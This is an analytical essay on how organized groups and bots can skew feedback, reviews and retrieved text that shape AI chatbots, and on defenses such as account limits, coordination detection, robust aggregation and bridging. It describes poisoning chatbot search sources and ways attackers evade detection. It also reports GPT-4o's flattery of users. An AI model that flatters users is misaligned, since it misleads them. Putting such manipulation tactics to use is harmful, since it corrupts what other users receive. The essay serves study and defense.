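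Public protest suited their purpose better than ratings, because a petition states the demand and shows a growing number of signatures, while a thumbs down does neither. Journalists can also report on a petition, which makes it embarrassing to ignore. Ratings would make more sense for a group that wanted to change a model without attracting attention, and such a group would be much harder to study.

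### Leaving ChatGPT

People dissatisfied with a declining organization can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Lai argues that #keep4o relied on voice because its members thought their companion could exist only on OpenAI's platform.

Organizers of the 2026 QuitGPT boycott asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly in protest at OpenAI's political connections. Joining a boycott is easier than sustaining a rating campaign, because canceling takes a few minutes and members don't have to repeat it every week. A boycott also limits cheating, since people can't cancel a subscription they don't have.

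A boycott can also shift user feedback in a way its supporters may not want, because people who leave stop rating the product. Suppose that 30 percent of a chatbot's raters dislike how it discusses immigration and the other 70 percent like it. If half of the critics quit, critics make up only about 18 percent of the remaining raters. Training on the new ratings would then reinforce the chatbot's current behavior more strongly, although the company might still respond to the lost revenue.

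### False praise for a steakhouse

In 2024, Londoners who were tired of finding tourists in their favorite restaurants began using Reddit to praise Angus Steakhouse, a chain known as a tourist trap. The joke was that visitors would go there instead, misled by the posts or by AI systems that used Reddit to answer their questions.

Posting false reviews takes much less work than changing a model through ratings. A chatbot that searches the web reads posts when someone asks a question, so a false review can influence its answer without any retraining. Some of the posts rose to the top of Google's results for steak sandwiches in London. That ranking shows that the posts were easy to find, but not that an AI system repeated them or that a tourist chose a bad restaurant as a result.

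The effect also depends on the posts remaining online. If Reddit deletes them, or if the search system learns to ignore the joke, a chatbot that looks up restaurants will stop finding the posts. By contrast, a preference that a model has learned from ratings would remain even after all the raters lost interest.

### Ninety thousand responses without a crowd

These campaigns involved real people, but automated programs can also submit responses. In late 2023, the British government consulted the public on plans to restrict smoking and vaping, including disposable vapes. According to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), it received 118,756 responses and concluded that automated programs had submitted 90,835. Their answers did not follow the route a person filling in the form would have taken, and many were duplicates sent rapidly from a small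 number of internet addresses.

Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of these responses in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the episode as the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. Nearly all the automated responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that opposition would have been 81.3 percent if every response had been counted. Without the automated responses, 79.6 percent of respondents supported restrictions.

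Whoever ran the programs therefore made a large majority look like a minority without persuading anyone. Madison thought distrust would grow with the number of people a dishonest plan needed, but this plan may have needed only one. It failed because officials detected the automated responses and left them out of their analysis, and the ban went ahead.

The method was crude, since the automated responses contained no written comments and all but two answered the same few questions. The study did not establish what kind of software produced them, and a simple script could have done it, although some newspaper coverage attributed them to AI. A language model could now write a different comment for each response, which would remove one of the clues but would not hide the small number of internet addresses.

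Maani and Gilmore could not identify who sent the responses or check the government's classification. They noted that the scale and consistency of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign and resembled earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. This is a reason for suspicion but not evidence against any company. They also cite an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organized campaigns. A campaign response may come from a real person who copied someone else's words, so it should not count as fake just because thousands of others match it.

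An AI company would face the same problem with less information. Officials could compare responses to the dozens of questions and comment boxes on a consultation form. A thumbs down has no text, although a company can still look at the conversation, the account and the timing.

### When is an organized group entitled to be heard?

A pooled score reflects how many people prefer something, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose a new model is slightly better for 99 users in a hundred, but describes images so badly that the other, who is blind, can't use it. The average rating will rise. If blind users then organize to mark the model down, they supply information that the average hid. Wu similarly argues that when a model is replaced, average performance can conceal large losses for some users.

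The #keep4o movement said it spoke for such a minority. In a survey of 604 people, 79 percent of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that automatic switching between models had made it harder or impossible to use. The campaign's supporters ran the survey, and people who loved the model were probably the most likely to answer, so the percentage can't be extended to disabled users in general, but it does give OpenAI a reason to ask them about the switching.

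Organization can also let a small group impose its taste on everyone else. If ten thousand fans of a politician rewarded every flattering answer about him, voters who asked a neutral question would get the fans' opinion presented as the chatbot's own. The fans would be a minority faction in Madison's sense if their aim was to deceive other voters.

Openness helps distinguish the two. When a group announces its demand, the company can weigh the group's reasons and other users can object. The announcement has to reach the people the campaign will affect. The Londoners joked about their plan on a public forum, but the plan worked only on tourists who had missed the joke. A campaign can be open without naming every member, since people under a repressive government may have good reason to rate propaganda anonymously.

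It also matters whether each person is counted only once. This happens almost automatically in a boycott, but the vape consultation fell far short of it, and #keep4o lies somewhere in between. Ten accounts wrote more than a quarter of the posts in Lai's sample. That is normal for a political movement and harmless if readers know it, but it would mislead OpenAI if the company treated each post as a different customer.

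Neither condition is sufficient. A million real people, with one vote each, could openly agree to reward insults against a small religious group, and they would be the majority faction that Madison feared. It also matters who is affected. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option, the change mainly affected people who chose it. The strongest argument against restoring it was that it might harm some of those people, but that concern is more about protecting users from themselves than about capture. Making every model warmer would have affected people who never asked for warmth. A group has a much better claim to a setting of its own than to a change in everyone's default, unless the default violates its members' rights.

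By these standards, #keep4o was mostly a legitimate campaign. Its members stated what they wanted, argued for it in public and asked for something that others could choose not to use. OpenAI still had no obligation to agree, since keeping an old model running costs money and the company also had to consider whether the model was safe.

### No public case of captured ratings

None of these episodes shows an organized bloc using mass ratings to change a deployed AI model. The #keep4o campaign was organized and may have influenced later models, but it worked through publicity. GPT-4o's flattery probably resulted partly from ratings, but not from a coordinated effort, and Tay's attackers didn't use ratings. The London reviewers tried to influence the text that AI systems draw on, and the vape consultation did not involve an AI product. The theory of collective action on algorithms and the laboratory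 experiments show that capture is possible under certain conditions, but not that anyone has done it.

The lack of a public case is only modest evidence that AI products are safe from capture. To demonstrate capture, an investigator would need to know which accounts rated which answers, show that the accounts had coordinated, and confirm that the company had trained on their ratings. The investigator would then have to retrain the model without those ratings and see whether its behavior changed. Only the company has the data and the model, and retraining can be so expensive that even the company may not try it.

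Outsiders therefore can't tell several very different situations apart. Perhaps no group has tried. Perhaps several have tried and the companies quietly discarded their ratings. Or a bloc may have succeeded with a change so small or specialized that neither the company nor other users noticed.

The public knows about the vape consultation because the government published how many responses it had rejected and British law let researchers request some of the records. But officials refused to release the technical details needed to check their work. Freedom of information laws generally don't give researchers a right to a private company's records. OpenAI could publish how many ratings it discards as coordinated without revealing how it detects them, much as Trustpilot does with fake reviews.

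## What makes coordination harder again, and at what cost?

Chatbot companies reveal little about how they filter ratings, but review sites have dealt with organized voters for almost twenty years, and researchers have tested many defenses on public data. Some defenses limit who may rate or how often. Others slow sudden bursts of ratings, look for accounts that act together, or combine ratings in a way that reduces a bloc's influence. These defenses tend to lose some honest ratings too. Few of the published tests used feedback on AI systems.

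### Making each rating cost something

If a site limits the number of ratings per account, anyone who wants to cast many ratings alone needs many accounts. With a limit of *k* ratings, a price of *p* dollars per account and *V* ratings to cast, the cost is

*V* × *p* / *k*

At ten ratings per account, 10,000 ratings take 1,000 accounts. The accounts would cost $40,000 if each had to own a $40 game, but $100 if a working account cost ten cents. Automation saves the labor of running the accounts, but someone still has to pay for them.

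Requiring proof of purchase makes coordination more expensive, but it doesn't hinder people who have already paid, such as the *Helldivers 2* reviewers on Steam, who all owned the game. Since 2016 Steam has also excluded from its scores reviews by people who got the game outside the store, because some developers had given free copies to friendly reviewers. That rule also excluded crowdfunding backers, who had paid the developer directly and were often a game's keenest supporters.

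In February 2019, Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects film reviews, stopped accepting audience comments on unreleased films after users attacked *Captain Marvel* before anyone could have seen it. Three months later it introduced an audience score that counts only ratings from people whose ticket purchase it can confirm. Someone who pays cash at a small cinema can still rate the film, but that rating doesn't count toward this score.

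Amazon marks reviews by confirmed buyers, and in 2016 it limited customers to five reviews a week of products they hadn't bought on Amazon. Dishonest sellers got around both measures by refunding reviewers who bought the product. The purchases were real, so the reviews carried Amazon's mark.

Sites can check identities instead. Van Roy and Yan, who studied the manipulation of recommendation systems, considered asking each user for a credit card number, but thought this would work only in some situations. It would be strange to ask this of people using a free chatbot, and it would exclude those without a card. It would also reduce privacy more than it does on a shopping site. OpenAI may keep the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, so an identity check could link the user's real name to questions about an illness or a government.

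X, formerly Twitter, has stricter rules for Community Notes, a program in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) lists the requirements as six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. According to the explainer *Be verified*, X admits eligible people at random from time to time, and they must rate other people's notes before they can write any. Random admission makes it hard for a group to bring in many members on the day it needs them. A patient group can still apply early, and the rules also delay honest newcomers who have something urgent to correct.

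### Slowing down a burst

Metacritic's 36-hour wait keeps people from rating a game before they could have played much of it, but angry users can come back when the wait ends. Steam lets people post at once and may leave the reviews out of the score afterward. Under a policy Valve announced in March 2019, software looks for unusual activity and employees investigate. If they decide the reviews are off-topic, the score omits every review from that period, including those by players who knew nothing of the protest. The reviews stay online, and shoppers can choose to include them in the score.

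Valve's definition of "off-topic" shows how such a rule can work against a sincere minority. The company counted complaints about copy protection as off-topic, reasoning that most players care less about it than the protesters do. The *Spore* buyers had a real grievance, but Valve's definition would probably have excluded their reviews too.

An AI company that trains every few weeks could easily hold back a burst of ratings until someone had investigated it. Cursor trains on a five-hour cycle, so even a one-day delay would lose much of the system's speed. The company would still have to decide what the burst meant, since some bursts, like the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, are justified.

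A group can avoid such a rule by spreading its votes over several weeks. People struggle to keep up a long campaign, but a program can cast three votes a day for as long as its accounts stay active.

### Finding accounts that act in step

Investigators can start from the ratings or from the accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, start from the ratings. Their software compares a batch of a product's ratings with the product's usual pattern and measures how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to match it. For example, changing one rating in a batch of 30 from three stars to five produces a distance of two stars divided by 30, or about 0.07. The software subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce, then adds the result to the score of every account that rated in the batch. An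 account that repeatedly appears in distorted batches therefore gets a high score.

Guo and colleagues tested this on old Amazon reviews by replacing six ratings in a batch of 30 with five stars and assigning them to invented accounts. When each invented account posted once, its score distinguished it from a real reviewer no better than chance. When each posted 16 times, it outscored a real reviewer about 80 percent of the time. Counting reviews would have worked even better in that comparison, because few real reviewers were so active. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test, in which they compared each invented account with a twin that had rated the same products at the same times in unaltered batches. With eight ratings each, the invented accounts outscored their twins 74 percent of the time.

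The other kind of evidence comes from accounts that repeatedly rate the same products. Guo and colleagues designed two attacks, each to evade one detection method. The first distorted the rating totals but shuffled the accounts so that no team stood out. The distortion score picked the right account 75 percent of the time, while looking for teams was no better than guessing. The second used fixed teams that kept rating together but left the pattern of ratings normal. Looking for teams identified all of them, while the distortion score was useless. With both attacks in the same data, the two scores together were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the better one alone.

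A small attack can even make its accounts look less suspicious. In another test, on products with many low ratings at the time, replacing only three of 30 ratings moved the batch closer to the product's usual pattern. The invented accounts then outscored their twins only 18 percent of the time.

Ordinary change is a bigger problem, because later batches that nobody had altered differed from the products' earlier pattern by an average of 0.104 after the correction for chance, while the six fake ratings added only 0.076. A chatbot's usual pattern would be even harder to establish, because it changes whenever the company releases a new model. Guo and colleagues tested only Amazon data, and they present the scores as a guide to which accounts to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing.

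They also leave out accounts that someone uses once and throws away, so an operator with cheap accounts can escape this method. That makes limits on entry more valuable. Looking for teams can also catch people who never agreed to act together. For example, the few hundred users who ask a chatbot questions in a language with few speakers will keep turning up on the same subjects.

### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

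A site can also keep every rating and change how it combines them. Suppose eight people rate a product 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10, and a bloc then adds zeros. The median is the middle rating, or the average of the middle two. The trimmed mean here drops the two lowest and two highest ratings and averages the rest.

| Zeros added | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
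| 2 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The median barely moves until the bloc approaches half of the raters, and then it falls further than the mean. The trimmed mean works well only while the bloc is small enough to be mostly trimmed away. The median also removes the reward for exaggeration, because a rater who thinks the product deserves a 4 lowers the median as much by giving a 4 as by giving a 0.

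But the median limits the influence of a minority with a real problem just as it limits the influence of a bloc. If the two zeros came from blind users who couldn't use the product at all, the median would still be 8.

Neither method can do much with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, because raters can't give extreme scores. The median of such votes is the majority's choice, so if 52 percent of raters prefer flattery, the result is the same as if all of them did.

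An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a company that trains on people's preferences is already using a voting rule, often without deliberately choosing one. They list resistance to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses a more elaborate rule, which designers call bridging. People who have tended to disagree in the past must rate a note helpful, as Twitter explained in *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*, which uses the program's original name. A political party therefore can't get a note published just by sending more supporters to rate it.

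The software predicts each rating, which is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, with the formula

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion. If both are on the same side, *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The software works out all these values, and so the scale itself, by finding the ones that best fit all past ratings. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the basic rule is to publish a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

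Suppose 100 raters have an *f*ᵤ of 1, another 20 have an *f*ᵤ of −1, none is unusually generous or harsh, and μ is 0.17, as Truong and colleagues found in X's data. All 100 on the larger side call a note helpful and all 20 on the other side call it unhelpful. The best fit solves two equations:

0.17 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1

0.17 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0

This gives *i*ₙ = 0.33 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, so the note stays hidden although 83 percent of its raters called it helpful. If 80 percent of each side had called it helpful instead, *i*ₙ would be 0.63 and *f*ₙ would be 0, and X would publish the note despite its slightly lower overall support.

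The same arithmetic shows where a bloc should attack. To hide the second note, 28 people on the smaller side would have to call it unhelpful. On the larger side it would take 136. Under a simple majority vote it would take 73 from either side, so bridging makes it easier to suppress a note if one side has few raters. Disguise can work in the other direction. If four accounts had built up a record of rating like the smaller side, they could get the first, partisan note published by calling it helpful. (X's software also pulls its estimates toward zero when it has few ratings, so the real numbers would differ.)

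People have openly tried to suppress community notes on X. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, after a note corrected one of its posts about Jacqueline Kennedy, the channel asked subscribers to "rate this community note as not helpful." X had been displaying the note, but it lost its helpful status about a day after the request. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another. It couldn't see who had voted, so the subscribers may not have caused the change.

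Truong and colleagues ran X's published software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Even when all the raters were honest, the software left more than 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished under most conditions. They then added coordinated raters who marked down only helpful notes from one side of the scale. When these made up about 20 percent of all raters, every helpful note from that side stayed hidden and the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or rated mainly one side's notes, coordinated raters making up as few as 5 percent of the total could hide 90 percent of the targeted notes.

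X's software removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match its final decisions. This filter worked in the simulations while bad raters were rare. Once there were enough bad raters to change the decisions, their ratings matched the decisions and the filter stopped removing them.

The simulated raters were spread across all the notes, while a real bloc can target a single note. The average note in X's data had about 71 ratings, so 18 more people would supply about a fifth of the total. Truong and colleagues did not test such an attack, and a fifth of one note's ratings may not have the same effect as a fifth of all raters.

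### Giving some raters more weight

X's formula counts all raters equally after adjusting for their opinions and generosity. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, multiply *i*ₙ by a number for each rater, ρᵤ, which measures how closely that person's past ratings have followed the notes' estimated quality. Raters with a higher ρᵤ get more influence. Giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable would have been simpler, but it would have backfired because strict partisans are very predictable.

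Goyal and colleagues tested the change on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They first corrupted the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 people, making a third of them vote by party, a third at random, and a third always in favor. When a corrupted rater was compared with an honest one, both picked at random, the corrupted rater had the lower ρᵤ 95 to 98 percent of the time. But corrupted raters still kept about half of the normal weight.

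In the test of coordinated suppression, 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters gave zeros to well-rated notes from the opposing side. The new method reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 8 to 39 percent. The attackers were real accounts with at least 50 earlier ratings, so they started with established reputations. The protection was weakest against groups of ten, whose members cast only about ten dishonest votes each. A group could exploit this by rating honestly for months and then using its reputation against a few targets. Automated accounts could do this with little effort.

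Newcomers are a problem for any such system. Goyal and colleagues give them normal weight until their record suggests otherwise. X's software treats a person with few ratings as politically neutral, and a neutral person's approval counts strongly toward a note's quality. This makes new accounts useful to a bloc. If newcomers started with no weight, the system would be safer, but it would take longer to reach decisions and would ignore people who rate only once.

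Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami had worked on this problem years earlier, for websites that recommend products. They borrowed from prediction markets, which reward people for improving a shared forecast, and from learning methods that adjust each person's influence over time. In their system, a rater gains influence by making predictions better and can do only limited harm before losing it. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate research program, they also proved that any recommender that can resist *n* fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* of information from each genuine one.

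A simplified version shows where the logarithm comes from. To withstand 1,000 fake accounts, a site could give every new account a thousandth of a normal vote, so that all the fakes together have one vote. If an account's weight doubles with each useful rating, an honest newcomer reaches full weight after ten ratings. If the site had to withstand a million fakes, the newcomer would need 20. The number of ratings needed grows slowly as the number of fakes rises, and automated accounts would have to supply useful ratings before they could do much damage.

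Chatbot users may not rate often enough for this to work. In Meta's data, only about one message in a thousand received a heart. At that rate, someone who sent ten messages a day would take almost three years to give ten hearts, so a company would discard most of its feedback. It would also need to know which ratings were useful. A recommender system can check whether a shopper later liked the product, but there may be no such check on an answer about abortion.

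### Teaching a chatbot to ignore trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried one of these defenses on feedback to an AI system in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a program to tell safe messages from offensive ones using labels from simulated users. Half of the users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. Without a defense, the program misclassified 31 percent of new messages, compared with 4 percent when all the users were honest.

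The researchers trained several copies of the program, each on part of the data, and used them to check the labels in the rest. Removing individual labels that disagreed with the predictions cut the error rate to 19 percent. The best method also removed everything from users who disagreed too often, which cut the rate to 12 percent. A perfect filter would have cut it to 8 percent. Checking users helps because trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly, so several doubtful labels from one person are stronger evidence of trolling than a single one.

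The method failed against trolls who supplied only offensive messages that were hard to recognize and labeled all of them safe. The error rate was 21 percent without a defense and 28 percent with the method that had worked best before. Nobody had supplied correct labels for such messages, so the program had none to compare with the trolls' labels. An organized bloc that rates a subject nobody else asks about would have the same advantage.

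The filter also removed some honest users' labels. With no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4 to 5 percent. That increase is small on average, but it could affect some groups more than others. If people from one community disagree with everyone else about whether a word is an insult, the filter may remove their labels first.

Ju and colleagues also examined 527 messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had released to the US public. Considering a user's other messages again made the bad ones easier to find. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on the filtered data, and those users hadn't given ratings, so the test covers only part of what a company would need.

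### Defenses for leaderboards

Chatbot Arena and similar sites hide the models' names until people have voted. Fleisig and colleagues found that this is weak protection. For models that anyone can download, they calculated how likely each was to have written a given answer, and more than 80 percent of their identifications were correct. They suggest making voters log in and verify themselves, and checking for people whose votes always help the same model. They acknowledge that such votes are hard to detect if a group spreads them among its members or if each member cheats only some of the time.

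A company can also raise its model's ranking by submitting copies of other models. Fleisig and colleagues propose limiting this by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The Pacific island nation of Nauru uses a similar rule in its elections, and tactical voting seems to work less well there than under Kiribati's rule. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulation, the change reduced the largest possible gain with ten copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

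To stop people from flooding a leaderboard with questions that suit one model, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting questions into groups and weighting the groups evenly. This could help speakers of small languages, whose votes would otherwise hardly count, but it would also make those languages much easier to capture. Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 votes in 40 languages, and 40 organized voters join a language that has only 20 honest votes. If every vote counted equally, they would control 0.04 percent of the total. If every language counted equally, they would control two thirds of their language's one-fortieth share, or about 1.7 percent of the total. Fleisig and colleagues did not test any of their proposed defenses on a live leaderboard.

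### Honest people who agree

Suppose several hundred blind users warn one another about a chatbot that describes photographs badly, and all rate its answers poorly in the same week. A rule against bursts of ratings would discard theirs, and a search for coordinated accounts would flag them. Using the median rating would give them almost no influence because they are few. A system that weights people by their record might give their ratings less weight because they disagree with sighted users.

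Bridging might not help them either. It requires approval from both sides of whatever disagreement divides raters most, usually politics, and sighted people on both sides may not notice a problem. It can also hold back true statements that only one side wants to hear. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports in *The trust consensus paradox* that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. When X did add a helpful note, the median delay was more than 15 hours, by which time most of the post's viewers had already seen it.

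Bridging would also need some redesign to work for a chatbot, because many people rate the same note but usually only one person sees a given answer. The company would have to group similar answers before it could tell whether opposing sides agreed about them.

Goyal and colleagues defend unequal weights by arguing that Community Notes collects information and is not an election, so it is reasonable to rely more on people who have been right. That argument is strong for the blind users' complaint, because the company can check the descriptions against the photographs. It is much weaker when people are rating tone or political balance, because a low weight may then mean only that someone wants something unusual.

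None of these methods stops a preference that people share without any contact. Users who each reward a little flattery have old accounts, rate at different times and answer honestly, so a search for coordination finds nothing. Bridging could make the problem worse, because a conservative and a socialist who otherwise disagree may both reward flattery about their essays.
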